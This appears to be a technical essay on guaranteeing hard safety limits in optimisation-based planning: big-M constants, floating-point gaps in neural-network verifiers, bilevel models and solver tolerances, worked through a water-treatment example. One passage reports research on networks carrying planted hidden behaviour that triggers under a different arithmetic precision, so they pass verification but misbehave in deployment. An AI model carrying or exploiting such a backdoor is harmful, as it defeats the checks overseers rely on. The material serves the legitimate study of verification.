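All three ranges are valid, but the first is four times as wide as necessary. The excess tends to grow with each layer. If another pair of neurons makes the prediction level off at 10 in the same way, the output is max(0, c) − max(0, c − 10), and its true range is 0 to 10. Interval arithmetic, given a range of −30 to 50 for c, produces −40 to 50, which is nine times as wide as the true range. A planner also chains one copy of the network for each time step, so the ranges can keep widening throughout the plan.

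Wide bounds also leave unnecessary gates in the model. A later neuron that computes max(0, c − 25) is always off, because c never exceeds 20. The modeller can delete its gate if the upper bound on c is the exact value, 20, but not if it is 50 or 31.25.

The gates also depend on each other. In the example, h₂ is never positive while h₁ is zero, so only three of the four on/off combinations can occur. Inputs that produce the same combination form a region in which the network is an ordinary linear formula. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) shows a network with two inputs and six neurons that has only 20 such regions, although six gates have 64 on/off combinations. The solver has to rule out the impossible combinations, which takes longer when the bounds are loose.

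Wu and colleagues tighten the bounds by minimising and maximising each state and action variable over the whole encoded problem. They stop each optimisation after a fixed amount of computation and use the bound proven by then. However, these optimisations already contain the original M for every neuron, so if that M is too small, the new bounds can be too narrow as well. Computing bounds layer by layer from the input avoids this problem, because each step uses only bounds already known to be valid.

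### The same weights in different arithmetic

With valid bounds, the encoding exactly describes a network that calculates with exact numbers. Real networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits, so their output can depend on the precision and on the order in which the software adds numbers.

Jia and Rinard tested how much this matters for a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in some range. Their verifier tried to prove that no small change to an image would change the network's classification of it. It turned this question into a MILP and solved it with Gurobi, much like the search for a dangerous flow. They took 32 images that the verifier had certified from each of two standard datasets, and adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just certify it. They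 then ran the network in five common ways, looking for a small change to the image that would alter its classification.

Researchers found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases, although the verifier had ruled out counterexamples in all of them. All five ways of running the network failed at least once on each dataset, but the least precise one accounted for 32 of the 82 cases. The weights were the same in all five, so a certificate that held in one implementation could fail in another.

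A less exact verifier did better. It certified 29 of the 32 original images from one dataset but none of the adjusted ones, because its overestimates kept it from certifying borderline cases. Those overestimates give some protection against ordinary rounding, but Jia and Rinard also constructed networks for which that verifier gave false guarantees.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), by Szász and colleagues, shows that an attacker can exploit the difference between how a network runs during verification and how it runs in deployment. According to Murray's summary in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), they planted hidden behaviour in networks that starts, whatever the input, when the network runs with a different precision or order of addition. A network may therefore behave harmlessly during verification but harmfully in deployment, even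 though its weights are the same.

Slides from Continental (2026), a car-parts company, explain why a network's output can fall outside a verifier's bounds even when the verifier rounds carefully. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³, because the format has no room for the last digit. So (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, while (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives the correct answer, 2⁵³ + 2. A verifier that adds in the second order gets an interval that contains only 2⁵³ + 2, even if it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If the deployed network adds in the first order, its result lies outside that interval, although the interval is valid for exact arithmetic.

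The order of addition may also vary between runs. *TAO* (2025) notes that deployed systems can give different results from one run to the next, partly because they schedule operations differently. Some systems force every run to give the same result, but this makes them slower and harder to build.

Murray proposes a verifier that accounts for rounding. The basic check uses a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how much the output can change for each unit of change in the input. Let m be the amount by which the winning class's score exceeds another's. If m > Kε for every other class, no input change of size ε or less can alter the classification in exact arithmetic. Floating-point results have no such constant, because rounding can make the output jump however small the input change is. Murray therefore adds a bound r on the effect of rounding and requires m > Kε + r.

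For three normally trained networks, a search at the usual values of ε found no input that broke a certificate from the exact-arithmetic check. Failures did exist at far smaller values of ε, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray then altered each network to make its rounding errors much larger while barely changing its accuracy. The exact-arithmetic check still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images for one of the altered networks, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. For the other two, it refuted 204 and 370.

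Accounting for rounding reduces the number of inputs that the verifier can certify. With 32-bit arithmetic, the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the verifier could certify fell from 95.40% to 95.31% on the easiest dataset, but from 35.95% to 27.52% on the hardest. The share did not fall with 64-bit arithmetic. Murray proved the theory with a proof-checking program, but the verifier used in the tests is a separate, unverified implementation.

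Most other verifiers assume exact arithmetic. One exception uses mixed-integer programming, but its developers tested it only on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) instead reason about the program code that runs the network. According to Murray, the networks in their benchmark have up to 170,000 parameters, and the tools solve few of the tasks.

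Engineers can also remove the mismatch by choosing a simpler, quantised network. Such a network uses only a limited set of values, so it can run in whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as no total overflows. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas base their constraints on the exact bits the network computes. The encoding can then match the deployed network exactly, but the network's predictions may still differ from how the water in the pipe behaves.

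### Model error and safety margins

A statement such as "the concentration stays at or below 20" can therefore mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Where the limit holds | What the claim means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| In the encoding | Every plan the constraints allow has an encoded prediction of at most 20 | Correct constraints and valid bounds for every neuron |
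| In the deployed network | The network as the site runs it also predicts at most 20 | For one plan, a run of the network on that plan. For all plans, a verifier that accounts for its precision and order of operations |
| In the world | The water at the tap has a concentration of at most 20 | A bound on the prediction error wherever the planner may go, and a safety margin at least that large |

If the network serves only as the planner's model, the site can easily check the second claim by running the network on each proposed plan and rejecting the plan if the prediction is too high. Proving the claim for all plans matters more when the network also controls the pump or raises the alarm.

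Say tests the third claim using a simulator of the true equations in place of the real world. All 58 plans satisfied their limits according to the learned model, and 55 also did in the simulator. The other three were navigation plans that had to finish with a coordinate between 6 and 7 and missed that range by less than 0.3. Model error caused these misses, so valid bounds and an exact solver couldn't have prevented them.

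An optimiser makes model error more dangerous. Suppose two plans would both produce a real concentration of 21, but the model predicts 19 for one and 23 for the other. The limit excludes only the second plan. The planner can therefore choose a plan because the model is wrong about it, so the average error on test data may be a poor guide to the error in the plans it selects. Wu and colleagues also warn that planners may explore states and actions very different from those in the training data. An extra hard limit, such as 5 ≤ x ≤ 30, can keep the planner within the range where the engineer has tested the model.

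Within that range, the engineer needs a bound on the error. The largest test error alone isn't enough, because the error may be larger between tested flows, but the engineer can calculate a bound from it by assuming a limit on how fast the error can change. For example, suppose the engineer measures the concentration at every whole-litre flow from 5 to 30, with accurate sensors and all other conditions fixed, and finds errors of at most 1. The single-neuron network's prediction changes by at most 2 for each extra litre. If the real concentration also changes by at most 2 a litre, the error changes by at most 4 a litre. Every flow in the range is within half a litre of a tested one, so the error is at most 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 throughout the range.

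The planner should then keep the predicted concentration at or below 20 − 3 = 17:

2x − 30 ≤ 17, so x ≤ 23.5

The margin lowers the highest permitted flow from 25 to 23.5. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the real concentration changes by at most 2 per litre. That limit has to come from knowledge of the pipes, and the calculation fails if a valve or a chemical reaction can make the concentration jump.

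Errors accumulate when the planner feeds one prediction into the next. Suppose the error in a single step is at most e, and a difference in the starting state changes the next prediction by at most K times that difference. If the total error after n steps is dₙ, then

dₙ₊₁ ≤ e + K·dₙ

The first term is the new error and the second is the error carried over from earlier steps. Starting from an exact measurement, with e = 1, the error after six steps is at most 3.7 if K = 0.8, at most 6 if K = 1 and at most 9.9 if K = 1.2. In the last case, a limit of 20 at the sixth hour needs a margin of 9.9, so the limit on the prediction is 10.1. The margin can be smaller in earlier hours, and measuring the real state after each step resets the accumulated error.

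Control engineers use a similar approach when they replace a controller with a network that imitates it. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) start from a controller that solves a planning problem at every step and already tolerates disturbances of a limited size. They treat any difference between the network's action and the controller's as one of those disturbances. If the difference stays within the permitted size, the original safety guarantee also holds for the network. This network learns the controller rather than the model of consequences, but in both cases the hard limit needs enough margin to cover a bounded error. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) deals with learned models of consequences that estimate their own uncertainty.

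The margin must also allow for rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn against choosing a small allowance without calculating it, such as verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming the result only for changes of up to 0.09999, because no proof connects the allowance to the actual error. For an ordinary network like those Murray tested, rounding error is tiny compared with a prediction error of 3, so better data near the limit would do more to reduce the margin. If the network comes from an untrusted supplier, a good test score doesn't rule out large rounding errors. Murray's altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original.

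## Bounds when the planner must predict another optimiser

A customer, a market or an attacker responds to the planner with whatever action serves it best, whereas pipes and tanks respond to the pump according to fixed laws. Operations researchers call planning for such a response a bilevel problem. The planner moves first, and the other party then solves its own optimisation problem, taking the planner's choice as fixed. *There's No Free Lunch* (Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues, 2019) lists energy markets, pricing and the defence of critical infrastructure among the applications.

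Suppose a factory downstream of the pump uses the treated water. It can tolerate a flow x of up to 30 litres of disinfectant an hour. Above that it has to add a neutraliser, and each litre of neutraliser offsets 0.1 litres of disinfectant. The neutraliser costs 1 a litre, so the factory adds the smallest amount n that is enough:

minimise n
subject to n ≥ 0, 0.1n ≥ x − 30

The factory adds no neutraliser at flows up to 30. It adds 50 litres at a flow of 35 and 100 litres at the cap of 40. Its waste water carries the neutraliser into a river that can take only 50 litres an hour, so a safety engineer wants to know the largest n that any legal flow can cause.

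The model needs constraints that only the factory's best response satisfies. Copying the factory's two constraints into it isn't enough, because they also allow any amount above the minimum, so the engineer's search could return a million litres. A planner could exploit the same gap to break a limit. If at most 20 litres of disinfectant an hour may leave the factory, the planner could run the pump at 40 and assume that the factory adds 200 litres of neutraliser. The real factory would add 100 and let 30 litres of disinfectant through.

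### Replacing the response with its optimality conditions

For a linear problem, a set of conditions identifies the best responses. The conditions use one new variable, called a dual variable, for each of the factory's constraints. At a best response, each dual variable equals its constraint's dual price, which is the amount the factory would save if that constraint were loosened by one unit. Let λ₁ be the dual variable for n ≥ 0 and λ₂ the dual variable for 0.1n ≥ x − 30.

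| Condition | For the factory |
|---|---|
| The response obeys the factory's constraints | n ≥ 0, 0.1n ≥ x − 30 |
| No price is negative | λ₁ ≥ 0, λ₂ ≥ 0 |
| The prices account for the cost of a litre | λ₁ + 0.1λ₂ = 1 |
| A constraint with room to spare has a price of zero | λ₁·n = 0, λ₂(0.1n − x + 30) = 0 |

These conditions guarantee that the factory has no cheaper response. If n′ is any other amount that its constraints allow, then since λ₁ + 0.1λ₂ = 1, the cost n′ equals λ₁n′ + 0.1λ₂n′, which is at least λ₂(x − 30). The same calculation for n gives exactly λ₂(x − 30), because the two products in the last row are zero. So n′ can't be less than n.

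Everything in the table is linear except those two products. Each product only requires that one of its factors be zero, so a gate can select which one:

λ₁ ≤ D·u₁, n ≤ P(1 − u₁)
λ₂ ≤ D·u₂, 0.1n − x + 30 ≤ P(1 − u₂)

When a constraint's binary variable u is 1, the constraint has no slack and its dual variable may be positive. When u is 0, the dual variable is zero and the constraint may have slack. P and D are big-M constants, P for physical quantities and D for dual variables. *BilevelJump.jl* (Dias Garcia, Bodin and Street, 2022) traces this encoding to a 1981 paper by Fortuny-Amat and McCarl, and describes software that writes it automatically.

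| Flow x | Neutraliser n | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 35 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

With P = 100 and D = 10, the engineer's search correctly returns 100 litres, twice what the river can take.

The encoding also lets the planner break ties in its own favour. Suppose the factory can buy two neutralisers, A and B, with the same price and strength, and the river's limit of 50 applies only to A. At a flow of 40, the factory needs 100 litres of neutraliser, in any mixture of the two. Every mixture satisfies the conditions, so the planner can assume that the factory will buy only B, but the real factory may buy only A and exceed the limit.

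Researchers call this the optimistic version of the problem. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (Buchheim, 2023) defines the pessimistic version, in which a plan is feasible only if every best response satisfies the planner's constraints. A hard limit needs the pessimistic version, which would lower the highest flow to 35. But the optimistic version is right for a worst-case search, because the engineer maximises the amount of A, so the solver breaks the tie in favour of the most harmful mixture.

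### Why prices have no physical limit

A modeller can get P from capacities and flow ranges, as for any physical quantity. *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms* (Pineda and Morales, 2018) points out that D is harder to get because no equipment limits a price. In the example, λ₂ is 10 because the neutraliser is weak. If each litre of neutraliser offset only 0.01 litres of disinfectant, λ₂ would be 100, even if the pump, its cap and the cost of a litre stayed the same.

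Maximising each price with a linear program works for the factory as described so far, since λ₁ + 0.1λ₂ = 1 keeps λ₂ at or below 10. But suppose the factory's equipment can add at most 150 litres an hour. The constraint n ≤ 150 has a price λ₃ of its own, and the condition on the prices becomes

λ₁ + 0.1λ₂ − λ₃ = 1

Now λ₂ and λ₃ can grow together without bound. For example, λ₂ = 1,010 and λ₃ = 100 satisfy the equation. Because of a physical limit, λ₂ has no maximum in the linear program. *On Big-M Reformulations of Bilevel Linear Programs* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2026) cites a general result that either the other party's feasible actions or its feasible prices are unbounded. Real actions usually have limits, so it is usually the prices that are unbounded. Kleinert and colleagues report unbounded prices in almost all the bilevel test problems in the literature.

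A valid D can still exist, because the model doesn't have to allow every feasible price. If the factory's problem has a best response, at least one optimal set of prices lies at a corner of the feasible set. Here that set has two corners, one at λ₁ = 1 and one at λ₂ = 10, each with all other prices at zero. These corners are the same for every plan because the flow x doesn't appear in the equation for the prices, so D = 10 is still enough. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) proves that large enough constants exist for any linear bilevel problem in which the two parties' joint choices are bounded.

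### Tuning by trial and error

Many modellers guess D and then test the guess. In the usual procedure, which Pineda and Morales describe, the modeller picks starting values for the constants, solves the model and checks whether any price or physical quantity equals its constant. If one does, the modeller raises that constant and solves again; otherwise, the modeller accepts the solution.

Suppose the engineer starts with D = 5. Any flow above 30 requires λ₂ = 10, so the encoding excludes it. The search for the largest n returns zero, for instance at a flow of 25 with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0. Both values are well below 5, so the test passes and the engineer concludes that no neutraliser reaches the river. A planner with the same constraints couldn't run the pump above 30, and would leave it off because 30 litres don't pay for the authorisation.

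Pineda and Morales's own counterexample has the same structure. The first party chooses x between 0 and 2 to maximise x + y, and the second chooses the smallest y ≥ 0 that satisfies x − 0.01y ≤ 1. The best total is 102, with x = 2, y = 100 and a Lagrange multiplier of 100 on the second party's constraint. With D = 50, the faulty encoding gives a total of 1, and the solver returns a solution in which no value equals its constant. Another solution with the same total has a multiplier of exactly 50, which would have prompted the modeller to raise D, but the CPLEX solver never returned it under any of the more than 20 combinations of settings that Pineda and Morales tried.

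They list published uses of this procedure in power-grid security analysis, investment planning and bidding by power producers. To improve the initial guess, they recommend first solving the version with products, using a nonlinear solver, and taking the size of the prices from that solution. The solution is only locally optimal, so constants based on it have the same weakness as constants based on past data.

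Setting D too small only removes plans. Whichever value a gate takes, it forces one factor of its product to zero, so every remaining plan still comes with a best response. Kleinert and colleagues write that the resulting solution may not even be feasible for the bilevel problem, but their constraints rule out infeasible solutions, rounding aside. As in the earlier safety checks, the danger comes from the missing plans.

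### Checking a constant before solving

Kleinert and colleagues asked whether a computer can efficiently check a given D, and considered two tests. One is whether every corner of the set of feasible prices lies within D. They proved that this question is coNP-complete. Every "no" to a question in the class coNP has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, which here would be a single corner with a price above D. A "yes" may have no short proof, because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The coNP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

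The proof relies on the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a route between two junctions of a road network can visit every junction exactly once. Ketkov and Prokopyev give a version in which each corner corresponds to a route between the two junctions that passes no junction twice, and one price equals the number of road sections on the route. In a network with 50 junctions, a route that visits all of them has 49 sections, so D = 48 covers every corner only if no such route exists.

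The other test ignores corners that are never the best prices for any plan. To pass it, D must be at least the largest price that occurs in any combination of a plan and its best response. Finding that maximum means optimising over all such combinations, so Kleinert and colleagues conclude that the test is as hard as solving the original bilevel problem. Computing each bound would require solving a separate bilevel problem instead of a linear program.

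Both tests are stricter than a planner needs, because a D that excludes some prices may still keep the best plan. Kleinert and colleagues expect that checking only whether D keeps the best plan is at least as hard, since that check also involves the planner's objective.

### Checking after solving

A modeller might hope that the encoding's solution makes the check easier. Ketkov and Prokopyev show that it doesn't, using a model in which the other party's only role is to force the planner's choices to be whole numbers. Let xᵢ be a choice between 0 and 1, such as whether to run pump i. For each i, the other party picks the largest yᵢ that satisfies

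2yᵢ ≤ xᵢ and yᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ

and the planner must make sure that yᵢ = 0. The best response is the smaller of xᵢ/2 and 1 − xᵢ, which is zero only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. With the other party's objective written as 2yᵢ, the prices λᵢ and νᵢ of the two constraints must satisfy 2λᵢ + νᵢ = 2. If xᵢ = 1, the constraint 2yᵢ ≤ xᵢ has room to spare, so λᵢ = 0 and νᵢ = 2.

| Choice | Prices at the best response | D = 1 | D = 2 |
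|---|---|---|---|
| xᵢ = 0 | λᵢ = 1, νᵢ = 0 | allowed | allowed |
| xᵢ = 1 | λᵢ = 0, νᵢ = 2 | excluded | allowed |

Suppose the site has three pumps, each earns 20 when it runs, and the power supply can run two at once. The best plan earns 40. With D = 1 and P = 1, the encoding only allows a plan that leaves every pump off, so the solver reports a profit of zero as the proven optimum. With D = 2, the solver would find the plan that earns 40.

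The faulty encoding gives the same answer whatever the pumps earn and whatever other constraints apply, as long as leaving everything off is feasible. Its solution therefore contains no information about whether a better plan exists. Even when that solution is known, deciding whether it solves the true bilevel problem is coNP-complete, because it requires deciding whether "everything off" is the best solution of an arbitrary 0/1 planning problem. Ketkov and Prokopyev extend the theorem to problems where the other party is a pure opponent, whose gain is the planner's loss. They also prove that both of Kleinert and colleagues' tests remain coNP-complete when the encoding's solution is available.

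Guaranteeing that a solution is approximately optimal is no easier. Ketkov and Prokopyev measure the error as a share of the gap between the best and worst feasible objective values. For any fixed share below 100%, deciding whether a solution's error is within that share is coNP-hard. In the proof, the objective is a single yes/no variable worth 1, which the planner may set to 1 only if the rest of the plan beats doing nothing. The plan with everything off is then either optimal or as bad as any feasible plan, so deciding whether its error is at most 99% of the gap would also decide whether it is optimal.

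These theorems rule out an efficient test that works for every model, but some models are still easy. For example, the required value of 2 follows directly from the equation 2λᵢ + νᵢ = 2.

### Valid constants and ways to avoid them

Kleinert and colleagues concluded that there was no hope of an efficient general method for verifying or computing a correct constant unless P = NP. Buchheim points out that only the part about verifying follows. A method can produce a constant that is certainly large enough without being able to judge one that somebody else has chosen. He gives such a method. After scaling all the numbers in the other party's problem to integers, let r be its number of constraints (apart from those that keep variables non-negative), c its largest cost and w its largest coefficient. A valid constant for the prices is

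D = c(1 + r · r! · wʳ)

For the factory without its 150-litre limit, r = 1, c = 1 and w = 10, so D = 11, only slightly above the 10 it needs. With more constraints, and the same c and w, the constant grows very quickly:

| Constraints r | Buchheim's constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 401 |
| 5 | 60,000,001 |
| 10 | about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |

Ketkov and Prokopyev call these values impractically large. But the formula uses only the other party's costs and coefficients, so changes to the planner's prices or the pump's cap can't invalidate D.

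A modeller who knows the particular problem can find a much smaller constant. Suppose that, instead of offsetting a litre of disinfectant, the factory can always buy clean water for 12. An extra litre of disinfectant then never costs the factory more than 12, so 12 is a valid constant for λ₂. It stays valid if the modeller adds equipment and limits to the factory's problem, provided nothing restricts how much clean water the factory can buy.

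Sometimes the problem's structure makes a bilevel formulation unnecessary. *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026) improves ORACLE, a method that maps all the energy-system designs whose cost is close to the minimum. ORACLE repeatedly looked for the point in a search region farthest from the designs found so far. This is a bilevel problem, because measuring each distance means finding the nearest point among the known designs and their mixtures. ORACLE encoded it with big-M constants and added gates with every design it found, until a single search took more than eight hours at the 94th round. Hajikazemi and Steinke prove that a farthest point always lies at a corner of the search region, so their method lists the corners and measures each distance separately. This took at most seven seconds per round over 247 rounds.

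Without such an insight, the modeller can declare each price and the room in its constraint as a special ordered set, which needs neither D nor P. The solver will often have to branch on these sets, since it can't find bounds for the prices either. Kleinert and colleagues recommend exact methods without big-M constants unless knowledge of the problem guarantees the constant. *A New Computational Approach for Solving Linear Bilevel Programs* (Mohammadi, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) proposes one that splits the problem into parts and still guarantees an optimal solution.

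For a safety check, the engineer can also drop the assumption that the factory minimises its costs and keep only its physical constraints. The largest n is then 150, the capacity of its equipment. This is a relaxation, so it can't miss a dangerous case, and it doesn't require price data. If the river could take 160 litres, this would prove the river safe however the factory behaved. With a limit of 50, a result of 150 is inconclusive, because the factory might never add that much.

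### Solving the other party's problem again

Once the planner has chosen a flow, the engineer can fix x at that value and solve the factory's problem on its own. This is an ordinary linear program without gates or big-M constants. If its lowest cost equals the cost of the response in the plan, that response is a best one. The factory may have other best responses, so the engineer then fixes its cost at the minimum and maximises the quantity that the hard limit restricts. If this worst response satisfies the limit, so does the plan, provided the factory's problem is modelled correctly. Neither D nor P appears in the check, so a wrong value for either can't affect the result.

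The check covers only the plan the engineer tests. In the search with D = 5, the solver returned a flow of 25 and no neutraliser. Solving the factory's problem again at a flow of 25 confirms that the neutraliser is zero and the prices are 1 and 0. Kleinert and colleagues prove that, when the best response and its prices are unique, comparing those prices with D shows exactly whether D is large enough for that one plan. D = 5 is large enough for the plan with a flow of 25, but the search still missed the 100 litres at a flow of 40.

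For a planner, this may be acceptable. The site can check that each plan obeys the limit before running it, and an unverified D costs at most some profit. The engineer's claim about the river covers every legal flow, so confirming it at one flow doesn't support it, but checking other flows can disprove it. At a flow of 40, the factory's problem gives 100 litres and a price of 10, which refutes both the claim and the constant.

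## Rounding, tolerances and exact solvers

The calculations so far treated every gate as exactly 0 or 1 and every sum as exact. Most solvers use 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. They can't always distinguish a small violation from a rounding error, so they accept any violation below a small tolerance. If a big-M constant is large enough, this tolerance allows a real flow of disinfectant, even when the constant is a valid bound.

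### What a solver counts as satisfied

Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* defines two tolerances that matter for a hard limit, with these defaults in version 13.0. The feasibility tolerance lets a plan exceed a constraint's right-hand side by up to 10⁻⁶. The integrality tolerance lets an integer variable lie up to 10⁻⁵ from the nearest whole number, so a gate at 0.00001 counts as 0 and a gate at 0.99999 counts as 1. IBM's *feasibility tolerance* and *integrality tolerance* give the same defaults for CPLEX.

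Solvers use the tolerances only to test candidate plans. They accept a plan that exceeds a limit by up to 10⁻⁶, but they don't add 10⁻⁶ to every limit and search the extra space.

The feasibility tolerance is harmless for the pump's cap because it allows a flow of 40.000001 litres an hour, only a millionth of a litre too much. But the tolerance is an absolute number, so its effect depends on the units. If a regional planner measured flows in millions of litres an hour, the cap would be 0.00004 and the same tolerance would allow 41 litres an hour. An engineer who can't accept any excess can keep the model in litres and write the cap as 39.999, which reduces profit by 0.003 an hour.

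To show the effect of units, Gurobi took a linear program with 2,172 variables and multiplied or divided each variable's scale by a random factor, which leaves the problem mathematically unchanged. With factors of up to 10³, the solver needed more steps to find the same optimum. With factors of up to 10⁷, it still reported that optimum but warned of a constraint violation of 839,220. With factors of up to 10⁸, it reported that the problem was infeasible or unbounded.

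Tolerances also make the answers to yes/no questions less reliable. No number satisfies both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰, but x = 0 passes the solver's test. Presolve can reverse the answer, because fixing a variable at a bound removes its tolerance. An engineer who asks whether any plan reaches a flow of 40.0000001 may get a yes or a no, depending on the settings. The threshold in a safety check should be further from the limit than the tolerance, for example at 40.001 for a limit of 40.

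### How a valid constant lets flow through

Suppose the modeller writes the authorisation rule as x ≤ 10⁷·y and puts the cap, x ≤ 40, on a separate line. The relaxation buys as little authorisation as it can:

y = 40 / 10⁷ = 0.000004

This costs 0.0004, so the profit is 119.9996. Normally the solver would branch on the fractional gate and find the true best profit of 20. But 0.000004 is within 10⁻⁵ of zero, so the solver treats the gate as 0, and the pump runs at 40 without authorisation. Since no plan can beat the relaxation, the solver also reports this plan as optimal.

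The leak opens at full flow once 40/M is no more than 10⁻⁵, which means an M of at least 4 million:

| M in x ≤ M·y | y at a flow of 40 | Counts as 0? | Plan the solver reports | Unauthorised flow that the tolerance could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | No | Authorised, profit 20 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | No | Authorised, profit 20 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00004 | No | Authorised, profit 20 | 10 |
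| 4,000,000 | 0.00001 | Yes | Unauthorised, profit 119.999 | 40 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000004 | Yes | Unauthorised, profit 119.9996 | 40 |

An M of one million is safe here only because the planner is trying to sell 40 litres. If customers needed only 10 litres one day, y would be 0.00001 and the planner could supply them without authorisation. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* documentation calls this effect trickle flow.

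A gate variable slightly below 1 causes the same problem. With M = 10⁷, the maintenance constraint x ≤ 5 + M(1 − m) allows a flow of 105 when m is 0.99999, so the limit of 5 isn't enforced even though the solver treats maintenance mode as on. This can happen if m is a variable that other constraints tie to the pressure, but not if the modeller enters m as the constant 1.

In *MIP numericall error*, the CPLEX user apscomeup (2011) reported what looks like a real case. The model required a quantity W to be at least 100.5 wherever the gate variable a equalled 1, written as W + 99,999(1 − a) ≥ 100.5. The solver returned an "optimal" answer in which W was below 100.5 at some points where the gate was supposedly on. A reply pointed out that a gate value of 0.99999 loosens the constraint by almost exactly 1. The user accepted this explanation, but the thread doesn't include a test of it. Since W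 was never negative, the coefficient 99,999 could have been 100.5, which would have reduced the possible error to about 0.001.

A modeller who enters the pump example into a commercial solver may not see the leak, because presolve often repairs it. If the model declares x ≤ 40 as a bound on the flow, presolve can tighten x ≤ 10⁷·y to x ≤ 40·y.

Presolve may miss a cap that follows only from several constraints together. Suppose the model doesn't declare a bound on x, but the pump feeds two pipes that can each take 20 litres an hour. The modeller writes the flow in one pipe as x/2 + d and in the other as x/2 − d, where the imbalance d can be positive or negative and has no declared bounds:

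x/2 + d ≤ 20
x/2 − d ≤ 20

Adding the two constraints gives x ≤ 40. Neither limits x on its own, because d could be any size. A presolve routine that examines one constraint at a time would leave the 10⁷ in place, and the leak would remain, even though a test on the simpler model would have passed.

### Closing the leak

The first remedy is to reduce M. With M = 40, the tolerance allows at most 0.0004 litres an hour. In Gurobi's example, reducing M from a million to a thousand cuts the possible leak from 9.999 to 0.01. The smaller M must still be a valid bound. Splitting one large coefficient into a chain of small ones doesn't help. Gurobi shows that six chained constraints that each multiply by 10 can still turn an error of 10⁻⁶ into an error of 1.

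If no small bound is available, an indicator constraint avoids the multiplication, as long as the solver doesn't convert it back to a big-M constraint with a large constant. Indicator constraints can be slow, though. On apscomeup's model, which had 1,500 binary variables, the big-M version took a minute, while the indicator version was still running after ten minutes. Someone on the forum replied that the faster answer might be wrong.

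Changing the solver's settings can also reduce the leak. The smallest integrality tolerance Gurobi accepts, set through *IntFeasTol*, is 10⁻⁹. With M = 10⁷, that would reduce the largest possible leak to 0.01 litres an hour, but very tight tolerances can make the solver much slower. CPLEX accepts a tolerance of zero, although rounding may still leave small deviations. If a deviation exceeds 10⁻¹⁰ at that setting, CPLEX returns a different status code from the usual "optimal", so the program that reads the plan has to check the code. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* setting, off by default, makes the solver try to avoid trickle flows. Tightening CPLEX's feasibility tolerance may make it falsely report that a problem is infeasible.

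A fourth remedy is to round every gate to the nearest whole number, fix it there and solve the remaining linear program. In the leaking example, y becomes exactly 0, so the flow and the profit also fall to 0. The new plan is legal, but it isn't the best one, because fixing y at 0 rules out buying the authorisation. The fall in profit from 119.9996 to 0 does reveal the leak. Sometimes no plan fits the rounded gates, as would happen here if a contract required at least 10 litres an hour.

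In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) measured how often this happens. They ran a basic version of the SCIP solver in floating-point arithmetic and examined each branch where it stopped searching. Whenever SCIP accepted a solution, they rounded its integer variables and used exact fractions to look for values of the other variables that satisfied every constraint. They always found such values on 57 ordinary problems, but on 12 of 50 problems that earlier researchers had chosen for their numerical difficulty, SCIP accepted at least one solution for which they found none.

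Very few of the individual decisions were wrong, about 5 in every 100,000 on the difficult problems. But one wrong decision can change the answer, as some of these minimisation problems show:

| Problem | Minimum reported by floating-point SCIP | Minimum in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| NS1866531 | 0 | 10 |
| BERND2 | 11,209 | 113,091 |
| ALU10_7 | 83 | At least 1,243,230, or no solution |
| AIM-200 | No solution | 200 |

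The last row is the most worrying for a safety check, because the solver missed a solution that exists.

Hoen and Gleixner then tightened SCIP's feasibility tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. On several problems the unrepairable solutions disappeared or the solver ran out of time, but on others the unrepairable solutions remained. The solver also explored many more branches, which created new opportunities for error, and one result they had verified before no longer passed.

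The last remedy is to check the final plan against the site's original rules. The checker applies the rule "no flow without authorisation" to the commands the site would carry out, here "flow 40, no authorisation". It rejects the plan whatever the value of M, because M isn't part of the rule.

Three details make such a check reliable. The checker should store numbers as exact fractions so that it doesn't miss a violation because of its own rounding. It should use only the actions from the solver's answer and recalculate everything else, such as tank levels, because a level in a floating-point solution rarely equals the sum of inflows and outflows exactly. The program should also round each flow to a value the pump's controller can accept before the check. Otherwise, the checker would reject a flow of 40.0000004 that the controller would have rounded to 40.

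### One plan or all plans

Checking a plan takes little computation because the checker only inserts the plan's numbers into the rules. A site with a thousand rules needs about a thousand small calculations, however long the solver took to find the plan. Wang and Abdulaziz (2026), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, describe a plan as its own certificate, because anyone can check it by executing its steps.

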